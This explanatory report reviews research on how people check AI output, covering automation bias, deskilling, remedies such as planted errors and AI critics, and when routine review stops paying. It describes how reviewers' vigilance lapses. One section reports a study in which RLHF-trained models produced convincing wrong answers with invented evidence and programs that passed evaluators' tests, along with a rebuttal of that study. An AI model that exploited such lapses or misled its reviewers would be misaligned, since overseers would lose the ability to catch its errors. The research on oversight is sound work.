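An expert who relies on a machine for long enough may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies in Poland that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. Four centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen, and doctors then used it for only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

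eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* describes this as a 6% decline in cancer detection. The study counted adenomas, and the decline was six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. With 1,443 examinations, it is unlikely to be a fluke. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points.

It is less clear that the doctors lost any skill. The study was observational and compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed. eWeek notes that the number of procedures rose, which may have left the doctors more tired. The patients may have differed too, especially if doctors chose which examinations to do with the AI. Three months is also a short time to unlearn something these doctors had done thousands of times.

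The researchers compared examinations in which the doctors had no machine output to follow, although some people have called the result automation bias. The doctors may have forgotten how to spot adenomas, or they may have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight them and searched less carefully when it was off. Doctors who have lost the skill need practice, while those who are only searching less carefully should recover within days of being told. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by switching the AI off for several months and measuring how quickly detection recovers, ideally in some centres while others carry on as before.

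The heart-sound trial hints at a third possibility. Participants remained just as accurate at classifying sounds on their own, but became less sure of their answers as they kept disagreeing with the AI. In a clinic, a doctor who has lost confidence might refer more patients to a colleague or wait for the machine's answer, and so get less practice. The trial covered only 40 recordings, so it can't show what a year of such work would do.

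Skill loss would especially undermine review, because the ministry relies on its economist to catch bad forecasts. If he stops making his own because the tool drafts them, he may become slower to recognise a bad one. The Polish study is a reason to watch for this, but it doesn't show that the same will happen to economists or to other endoscopists.

### From clinics to ministries

None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts or policy advisers. Two earlier studies came closer, but neither measured how often a working analyst catches an error in a machine-written assessment. The CETaS exercise with senior British officials contained no real errors for them to catch, and the West Point cadets were identifying aircraft, not judging a foreign government's intentions. Agencies may have measured this privately, but the published figures are mostly medical.

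The attention account probably applies to analysts in ministries too, because it requires only a machine that is usually right and a person with other work to do, and ministries have both. Pilots, doctors and teachers have all made errors by following machines, so it would be surprising if analysts did not.

The figures from these trials may not apply to analysts, who have advantages the doctors lacked. An analyst can look up a source, ask a colleague or leave a draft until the next day, while participants in the heart-sound trial had only a recording and one word from the AI. The officials in the CETaS exercise also scrutinised AI-based reports more than they would other intelligence. If analysts do the same in their daily work, they may catch more errors than the doctors did, but also reject more good assessments.

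In other ways the analyst is worse off than the doctors in the drug experiment, who learned the outcome within seconds and still went wrong. An analyst may wait a year for the outcome, and he can't judge a forecaster by the result of one "70% likely" forecast any more than he could judge a drug by one patient's recovery. He also reads several pages of argument rather than a single verdict, so he can miss an error that lies in what the text leaves out.

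Greek humanities teachers clearly tended to let a harsh AI score stand, while those who taught science and mathematics showed almost no such tendency. Both groups used the same checklist, and the difference between them was not firmly established. Still, judging a political assessment is more like marking a history essay than marking algebra. Without a firm answer to check against, a reviewer who can't point to a definite mistake may find it hard to justify overruling the machine.

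Which result applies also depends on the analyst's task. When he decides whether a flagged account belongs to an influence campaign, he is much like the radiologists, with one case and one suggestion in front of him. When he checks a date or a name, he is more like the quiz players, because he can recognise the right answer or look it up. The devaluation forecast is most like the drug experiment, in which evidence arrives gradually and no single case is conclusive.

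A ministry could measure how often its own analysts miss errors by planting some in their ordinary work. It should do this in a normal week, with the usual meetings and deadlines, because a test without competing tasks could underestimate how many errors they miss. Participants in the 1993 study caught nearly everything when they had only the gauges to watch.

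## Ways to make reviewers catch more errors

Suppose the ministry plants errors in its analysts' ordinary work and finds that the analysts miss most of them. Before choosing a remedy, it should find out why. The expert in the earlier example caught only 43% of the wrong forecasts, mainly because he examined just 60% of them. Examining 90% of them would raise his catch rate to 65%, whereas recognising every error he looked at would raise it only to 48%.

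### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer can write down her own answer before she sees the machine's, then decide whether to change hers. This makes her examine the case, and the machine's answer can't influence her first judgment.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs on 199 online participants. The participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI advised them and named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people picked out the ingredient, with those three designs pooled:

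| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the three designs more than tripled the share of right answers, though people with no AI still did much better. Overall accuracy barely changed, so participants must have done worse when the AI was right. Based on the averages, their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%.

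Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the tool errs. If the same changes applied to the official's 1,000 judgements, of which only 100 are wrong, she would correct 19 more of the wrong ones but reject about 45 more of the right ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong judgement did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This estimate is rough because it applies rounded averages from lay people choosing food to an official's work.

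The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first over a 30-second delay. Participants who liked and trusted a system less tended to do better when its AI was wrong. An office therefore shouldn't choose a design by asking reviewers which one they prefer.

Later results on judging before seeing the AI's answer are mixed. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments, several of which varied whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. Agudo and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's suggestion first were more likely to follow its mistakes. But in a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues, showing the advice first improved accuracy, even though wrong advice then had more influence. Doctors who judged first either clung to their own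 answer or, when the AI agreed with them, trusted it too much. Judging first also seemed to help the trainee teachers described earlier, but it made the doctors in the heart-sound trial less accurate.

Time may explain part of the disagreement. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to look at a case before seeing the AI's suggestion. The suggestion influenced them more when they had less time to decide afterwards. Judging first makes a reviewer examine the case, but it doesn't give her the confidence or time to overrule the AI.

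An economist could therefore write down his probability of devaluation and his two main reasons before he opens the tool's assessment, and then compare both the numbers and the reasons. At ten minutes each, the official's 200 doubtful judgements would take about 33 hours. The notes would also record the first judgements the ministry needs to measure how often analysts abandon a right answer for a wrong one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends the practice partly because it leaves such a record, though the paper concerns people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

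### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable but often fail to make decisions more accurate. Many designers had hoped that reviewers would reject a wrong answer once they saw the faulty reasoning behind it. But in one study that Romeo and Conti cite, maps of the areas that had influenced an AI helped radiologists only when the AI was right, and encouraged them to diagnose disease that wasn't there when it was wrong.

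*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and that letting a mistake through would cause her 100 minutes of trouble. Checking would spare her five minutes of trouble on average, so she will do it only if it takes less time than that. She will therefore check the claim if it comes with a reference she can look up in two minutes, but not if it comes with a page of reasoning that takes 20 minutes to verify.

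In one experiment, participants solved mazes with four possible exits, helped by an AI that suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. The path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest ones (50 squares by 50), participants who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Those mazes were hard to solve, but the highlighted path was easy to follow. In further experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI more when they were easier to follow, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for right answers.

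Errors in the mazes were unusually easy to see because the AI's wrong paths went through walls. A flaw in a language model's argument about currency reserves is less obvious, and a reviewer may have to redo the analysis to find it.

A trial with specialists suggests that step-by-step reasoning may not solve this problem. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. GPT-4 gave the others a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

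| | Diagnosis only | Five possibilities | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy (first choice) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues credit the step-by-step format with helping radiologists spot the model's errors. It did much better than the list of five, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. They also followed 94% of the right diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning, so many of them probably weren't checking the steps. Part of the gain came from the model, which was more accurate when it had to reason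 step by step. The format's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but not when the researchers kept only the cases the model got right in every format or wrong in every format.

Explanations may also have opposing effects on the same person. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reports an online experiment in which 200 people estimated prices using an AI's advice, with or without explanations of that advice. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer cases of abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But it was also associated with greater trust in the AI's competence and a feeling that the AI was responsible for the result, both of which were associated with more such cases. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but only measured these perceptions,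 so the evidence for this chain of causes is weaker than if they had varied each link.

The ministry should therefore ask its tool for evidence that a reviewer can check quickly. Next to the claim that reserves cover less than three months of imports, the tool could show the line for reserves in the central bank's accounts, the import figure and the division. A clerk could check all three in a few minutes. An economist would still need to check the argument from low reserves to devaluation.

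### Nudges that point to doubtful cases

A nudge changes how a choice looks without removing any option. After their trial of AI-trained doctors, Qazi and colleagues tested two nudges together on 72 doctors who also had training in AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of these recommendations. Half the doctors also saw the nudges, which were ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The ratings were the average of three other language models' assessments.

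Doctors who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points on average. But an average over all six cases can't show whether the nudges also led doctors to reject some good recommendations. The study also needs repeating, because the interval includes effects too small to matter and Qazi and colleagues posted it as a preprint in June 2026, before peer review.

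The traffic light probably helped more than the benchmark score, because only the light could direct a doctor's limited time to the flawed cases. But it may work less well in practice than it did here, because people planted the errors and the three rating models had no special reason to make the same ones. Other models are more likely to miss a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, and the light would then stay green. The light adds little work per case, only three more model queries and a glance from the doctor.

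### Making reviewers answer for their checks

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to explain what they did. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz report six experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees. Participants who were less accountable for monitoring an AI's output became more complacent and approved more false information. Difficult tasks and heavy workloads made this worse, so accountability would matter most in a busy ministry.

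A 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick also found less automation bias when people were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But Romeo and Conti describe a hiring experiment in which emphasising people's responsibility did not make them check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly. Warning them that the AI could make mistakes did make them check more thoroughly, and people who did so made better decisions.

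The difference may be because a reminder of responsibility doesn't mean anyone will look at the work. An analyst has a reason to open the accounts if he knows a colleague may ask which page he looked at. The ministry could pick five approved assessments a month at random and have the reviewer spend ten minutes going through the sources for each, which would take each person less than an hour a month.

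Accountability can also make reviewers too cautious. If the ministry blames the economist for every error he passes but never asks about the good forecasts he rejects, he can protect himself by rejecting anything doubtful. The ministry should therefore also examine a sample of his rejections. Ben Green's objection applies here too, because it's unfair to blame a reviewer who lacked the time or evidence to catch the error.

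Mitchell and colleagues suggest removing output targets that penalize careful checking and choosing overseers who gain nothing from approval. They also propose tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also game the measure by leaving the page open while they do something else.

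### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Seeded errors can also keep a reviewer attentive. Airports have long used this technique in baggage screening, where it is called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns immediately whether she caught it.

People searching for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, participants searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, published in 2007, short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people miss fewer targets when these became rare again.

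The later experiments also showed that rarity mainly made participants less willing to report a target, rather than less able to distinguish targets from other objects. A remedy that makes people more willing to report targets will therefore also produce more false alarms. If the ministry plants errors, it should expect its reviewers to reject more good assessments, and it should count those rejections too.

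Suppose a reviewer checks 20 judgements a day from a tool that gets one in 200 wrong. She will see a real error about once every two weeks. If a colleague adds one planted error a day, she will have something to find every day. Review will take the ministry about 5% more time, plus the time needed to write the planted errors and remove any she misses.

The evidence from baggage screening may not carry over fully to written assessments. A screener knows roughly what a gun looks like, but an error in a forecast can take almost any form. A reviewer may instead learn to spot her colleague's style of mistake. Airports also combine the images with training and supervision, so it is hard to tell how much the images contribute by themselves.

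Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that reviewers who miss one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. That seems better than a reprimand, which would encourage reviewers to hunt for the planted errors and neglect the rest. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, to preserve the skills reviewers need. These proposals draw on earlier research about fatigue and automation, but the paper doesn't test them.

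### Dividing cases between machine and reviewer

An office can also change which cases a reviewer receives, whereas the remedies above try to change how she handles them. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky propose a way to choose these cases in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). The office shows people the AI's prediction and measures how often they are right at each level of the AI's confidence. It doesn't need to know whether their mistakes come from inattention, overconfidence or distrust, because the measured accuracy already reflects the effects of all three. Economists call this measure a sufficient statistic, meaning it contains all the information needed for the decision.

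Here is an invented example with the official's better tool:

| Tool's stated confidence | Judgements | Right if nobody reviews them | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 (95%) | 752 (94%) |
| 70% | 200 | 140 (70%) | 164 (82%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 916 |

The reviewer improves the doubtful judgements but slightly harms the confident ones, because among them she overrules more right answers than wrong ones. If she reviews only the 200 doubtful judgements, the total number correct rises to 924 (760 + 164), and the ministry needs a fifth as many reviews. Her accuracy on the doubtful ones may improve once she has more time for each, or decline if she tires of seeing only hard cases, so the ministry should measure it again after the change. The 40 errors among the confident judgements would go unreviewed, which is a good reason to keep checking a small random sample of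 those judgements.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's predictions. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people, because showing people the predictions added almost nothing.

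The best evidence from real work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 9 or lower, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on high-risk scans.

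The results on the trial's main question appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
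| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, with no sign that they missed more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't prove that AI-supported screening reduces them. It was designed to show only that the new method was not appreciably worse.

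The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit to patients. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the patient, though finding those still raises the percentage.

MASAI also can't show how much of the result came from dividing the cases, because the radiologists saw the machine's scores and marks too. The trial supports giving extra reviewers to the riskiest cases instead of spreading them evenly, but it doesn't support leaving low-risk cases entirely to the machine, because a radiologist still read every scan. The ministry could have two economists read the forecasts its tool rates as most doubtful and one read the rest, provided it has tested whether those doubtful forecasts are wrong more often.

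### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that looks for errors in another model's output and points them out to the reviewer. It could help with long assessments, where a reviewer can't examine every claim closely. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained critics to find bugs in code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false bugs.

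These critics used models that are now old, and newer ones probably find more. But a critic that shares the author's weaknesses will pass the errors they have in common, and different companies' models share many. The reviewer may then treat the critic's silence as a sign that the text is sound. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors, and a reviewer working alone catches 40. A critic flags 70% of the errors it wouldn't make itself and 10% of those it would. The reviewer catches 90% of the flagged errors. Among the rest, she catches 40% if she checks as carefully as before, but 10% if she relaxes:

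| Errors the critic would also make | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Caught if she checks the rest as before | 75 | 60 | 45 |
| Caught if she relaxes | 66 | 42 | 18 |

If she relaxes and the critic would make half of the tool's errors, she catches only two more errors with the critic than without it. If the critic would make all of them, she would catch many more without it. The ministry can test whether reviewers relax by planting some errors that the critic is known to miss and seeing whether reviewers still find them.

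A critic is most useful when it has evidence that the author lacked. A simple program that compared every match in a police report with a list of fixtures would have caught the West Ham error, even if it couldn't assess crowds at all. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automating every check that doesn't require judgement, which leaves the reviewer more time for the rest.

### The remedies ranked by evidence

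This section ranks remedies by how strongly the evidence suggests that each would help an office catch more errors, or catch as many with less work. Judging first is one of the most thoroughly tested remedies, but it ranks low because its results conflict.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dividing cases by risk | Trial with over 100,000 women in ordinary screening | Needs risk scores that pick out the errors |
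| 2. Case-by-case warnings, including AI critics | Trial with 72 doctors, and experiments with summaries and code | Models share errors, and reviewers may relax |
| 3. Evidence that is quick to check | Maze experiments with consistent results | Real errors are harder to see |
| 4. Planted errors | Laboratory searches for rare targets | More false alarms, and little testing on written text |
| 5. Accountability for checking | Several experiments, mostly favourable | Reminders alone may do nothing |
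| 6. Judging first | Many experiments, some with professionals | Helps in some and harms in others |
| 7. Breaks, rotation and unaided practice | Research on fatigue and loss of skill | Little testing with reviewers of AI output |

The first remedy ranks well ahead of the others because MASAI measured patients' outcomes over the following two years. The order of the rest is much less certain. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. One good trial in a ministry could move the judging-first remedy to second place or the planted-errors remedy to last.

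Wherever planted errors rank among the remedies, an office can also use them to test the others. For a month, the ministry could randomly assign each analyst either to judge first or to receive traffic-light warnings. It could plant the same 50 errors in both groups' work, then count how many errors each group catches and how many good assessments it rejects.

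## Whether routine review keeps its value as models improve

The ministry could also learn from a month of planted errors whether it should keep reviewing every output. A reviewer has plenty to catch when the tool errs once in ten judgements. If it errs once in a thousand, she has to read 999 sound judgements for every bad one, and she will probably reject some of the sound ones.

### What one review is worth

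The value of reviewing one output is the loss the reviewer prevents, minus the harm she does by rejecting right outputs, minus the cost of her time:

Value = *e* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *f* × *H* − *c*

Here *e* is the tool's error rate, *d* is the reviewer's detection rate, and *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong output. The share of right outputs she rejects is *f*, each of those false rejections does harm *H*, and her time costs *c*. Suppose she catches 70% of errors and rejects 5% of right outputs, a false rejection costs $200 in delay and rework, and each check takes $5 of her time:

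| | 10% errors, $1,000 each | 1% errors, $1,000 each | 0.1% errors, $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | $70 | $7 | $70 |
| Harm from false rejections | $9 | $9.90 | $9.99 |
| Reviewer's time | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Value of one review | $56 | −$7.90 | about $55 |
| Share of her rejections that are mistaken | 39% | 88% | 99% |

If a wrong output costs $1,000, review stops paying for itself once the error rate falls below about 2.1%. If it costs $100,000, that threshold drops to about 0.021%, or one error in 4,700 outputs.

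In the middle column, the reviewer's false rejections cost more than she saves by catching errors, so the ministry would lose money even if she worked for free. Even perfect detection wouldn't help enough, because it would raise the loss prevented to only $10. Rechecking her rejections would help more. If a colleague spent $20 worth of time on each one and reinstated every correct output, the value of a review would rise from −$7.90 to about $0.90.

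The right-hand column depends almost entirely on the $100,000 figure, which is usually the one an office knows least about. Most wrong sentences in a briefing do no harm because nobody acts on them, but occasionally one contributes to a very bad decision.

### How long a reviewer should look

The formula assumes every check costs $5, but a reviewer can spend two minutes on a draft or twenty. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, worked out how long she should spend on each draft as the tool improves. In his example, she needs five minutes on average to find an error that is there, fixing it takes ten minutes, and an error she misses takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 ÷ (600 − 10)).

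| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

The last column barely changes because a sensible reviewer stops checking when another minute is no longer worthwhile, and the remaining risk at that point is the same whichever tool wrote the draft. A ministry that replaces a tool with a 10% error rate with one that has a 1% error rate therefore saves more than 11 minutes of review per draft, but its officials still read about as many errors as before. To get cleaner assessments, the ministry would have to make errors quicker to find, for example by putting the source next to each claim, or buy a tool whose drafts are below that level of risk before review.

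That exact result assumes that a reviewer's chance of finding an error stays the same from minute to minute. When Lijo tried other assumptions, the share of errors that got through changed slightly. A more robust finding is that a reviewer who trusts the tool too much works faster and lets more errors through. If she thinks the tool errs a tenth as often as it does, she saves about 12 minutes on each draft from the 10% tool, but the office has lost 33.5 minutes once other people have dealt with the extra errors. If she instead thinks the tool errs ten times as often as it does, the office loses only about seven minutes.

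Lijo tested whether an AI reviewer checking briefs against company filings would check less if it expected fewer errors. With the true error rate, the reviewer passed no wrong figures. When he told it the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment is weak evidence about people, who seldom know a tool's error rate and don't recalculate their effort whenever it changes.

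### Whether the detection rate holds

So far the reviewer has caught 70% of errors, however rare they were. But Jeremy Wolfe's experiments showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Training doesn't prevent this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists and American airport screeners. Radiologists look for rare targets every day. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened.

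The effect is also hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing them to slow down, and only practice periods with many targets helped. Pooling several people's answers may not help much either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), crowds usually missed fewer targets than individuals, but not when only 10% of the images contained one, because most individuals then missed the target and the majority answer was wrong too.

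In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images. They attribute misses of the rarer targets mainly to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter sessions should help reviewers more than better instructions would.

Because people are less willing to report anything when errors are rare, false rejections should fall along with detection. Suppose a better tool makes the reviewer catch 40% of errors instead of 70%, and reject 2% of right outputs instead of 5%. With a 1% error rate and $1,000 errors, the value of a review rises from −$7.90 to about −$5. With a 0.1% error rate and $100,000 errors, it falls from $55 to $31. Lower vigilance therefore shrinks both the loss from reviews that weren't worth having and the gain from those that were. In the second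 case, review would be worth its cost until detection fell to about 15%, with false rejections still at 5%, but nobody would know whether detection had fallen that far without testing the reviewer.

Searching for tools in cluttered pictures is very different from reading a forecast. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied a task closer to office work. He hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey, so he knew each candidate's actual ability. He gave some recruiters an AI that was right 75% of the time and others one that was right 85% of the time, and told them which they had.

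| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent on each application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI "fell asleep", but they spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while the weaker AI made people work harder. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance, and only a ten-point score that also counted the recruiters' confidence separated the two groups, and only barely. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the two AIs were also described differently ("performing very well" against "performing well"), so it isn't clear what the recruiters were responding to. He doubts the difference in accuracy would appear again, but is more hopeful about the difference in time. The experiment is decent evidence that reviewers match their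 effort to how good they think a tool is, but weak evidence that a better tool leads to worse decisions.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* studied people using a mock model that drew boxes around targets. As the model became more accurate, participants worked faster and got more answers right overall, but they also accepted more of the boxes it had drawn around the wrong thing.

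Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that, in his own research, people relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers. This reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

People seem to become more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that nothing on the screen revealed. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. But if one correct result is enough to relax people, a tool that fails once a month won't keep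 them alert.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. In the formula, *c* would then rise as *d* falls.

### Errors that become more convincing

Reviewers can also fail even when they try hard. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a computer program.

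| Wrong outputs that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the model's accuracy. Its wrong answers became more consistent and included better-sounding invented evidence, and its wrong programs passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent as long checking as before, or slightly longer, so they missed errors because they failed to recognise them.

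A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on what caused this. They examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answers to more than 85% of the questions. The program that scored the answers wasn't given the passages. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound right without learning to answer correctly. When they restored the passages in one of the three setups and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the original result disappeared.

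Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but they didn't repeat the tests on people. The 2024 experiment therefore still shows that some wrong answers get past attentive people. It doesn't show that ordinary training makes models produce more such answers, so it isn't a reason for the ministry to assume that its next tool will be harder to check.

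### When a person and a machine do better together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. People working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better.

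Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern. Collins notes that their decisions were 74% accurate, while the AI they used was 85% accurate. For every 100 applications, they must have overruled the AI at least 11 more times when it was right than when it was wrong.

As models improve, adding a human reviewer will make results worse on more tasks. The experiments showing this effect are probably the best general evidence against having a person approve every decision, but they have two gaps. First, an average over experiments usually counts every mistake equally, so a reviewer who spoils ten trivial decisions and prevents one disaster appears to do more harm than good. Second, an office has to know whether the person or the model is better at a task before it can assign the task to the better one, and it can't find that out without checking outputs.

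### When the reviewer's standard is wrong

A reviewer who checks outputs against an answer key or checklist will mark correct outputs wrong wherever the key or checklist is wrong. This hardly matters when the tool is poor, because most disagreements come from the tool's errors, but when the tool is very good, most may come from errors in the key or checklist.

Two well-known AI tests have already reached this point. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems that professional developers had screened for faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had test cases that rejected correct solutions. The rest of the set should be better, because OpenAI chose those problems for their failures, but even if the rest had no faults, about 16% of the whole test would be defective. OpenAI had an interest in blaming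 the test, but the research institute Epoch AI has since rated it flawed as well. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of its own test, FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems written by specialists. The new version dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

Few ministries have the resources to develop standards this carefully. If the economist's checklist lists reserves under three months of imports as a danger sign, he will reject a sound forecast about a country that has low reserves but a guaranteed credit line from a neighbour, and record an error by the tool. In the first example, with a tool that errs 1% of the time, seven in eight of the reviewer's rejections were mistaken, so each rejection should prompt the ministry to examine its checklist as well as the output.

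### The case for cutting routine review

Two arguments for stopping routine review follow from the formula. A good tool leaves few errors to catch, and reviewers don't wrongly reject fewer good drafts just because the tool makes fewer errors. A third argument is that an AI can produce drafts faster than people can read them, and reviewers who can't keep up will start to skim.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times. Their reported shares imply roughly the following for every 100 pull requests at the start:

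| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote comments | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

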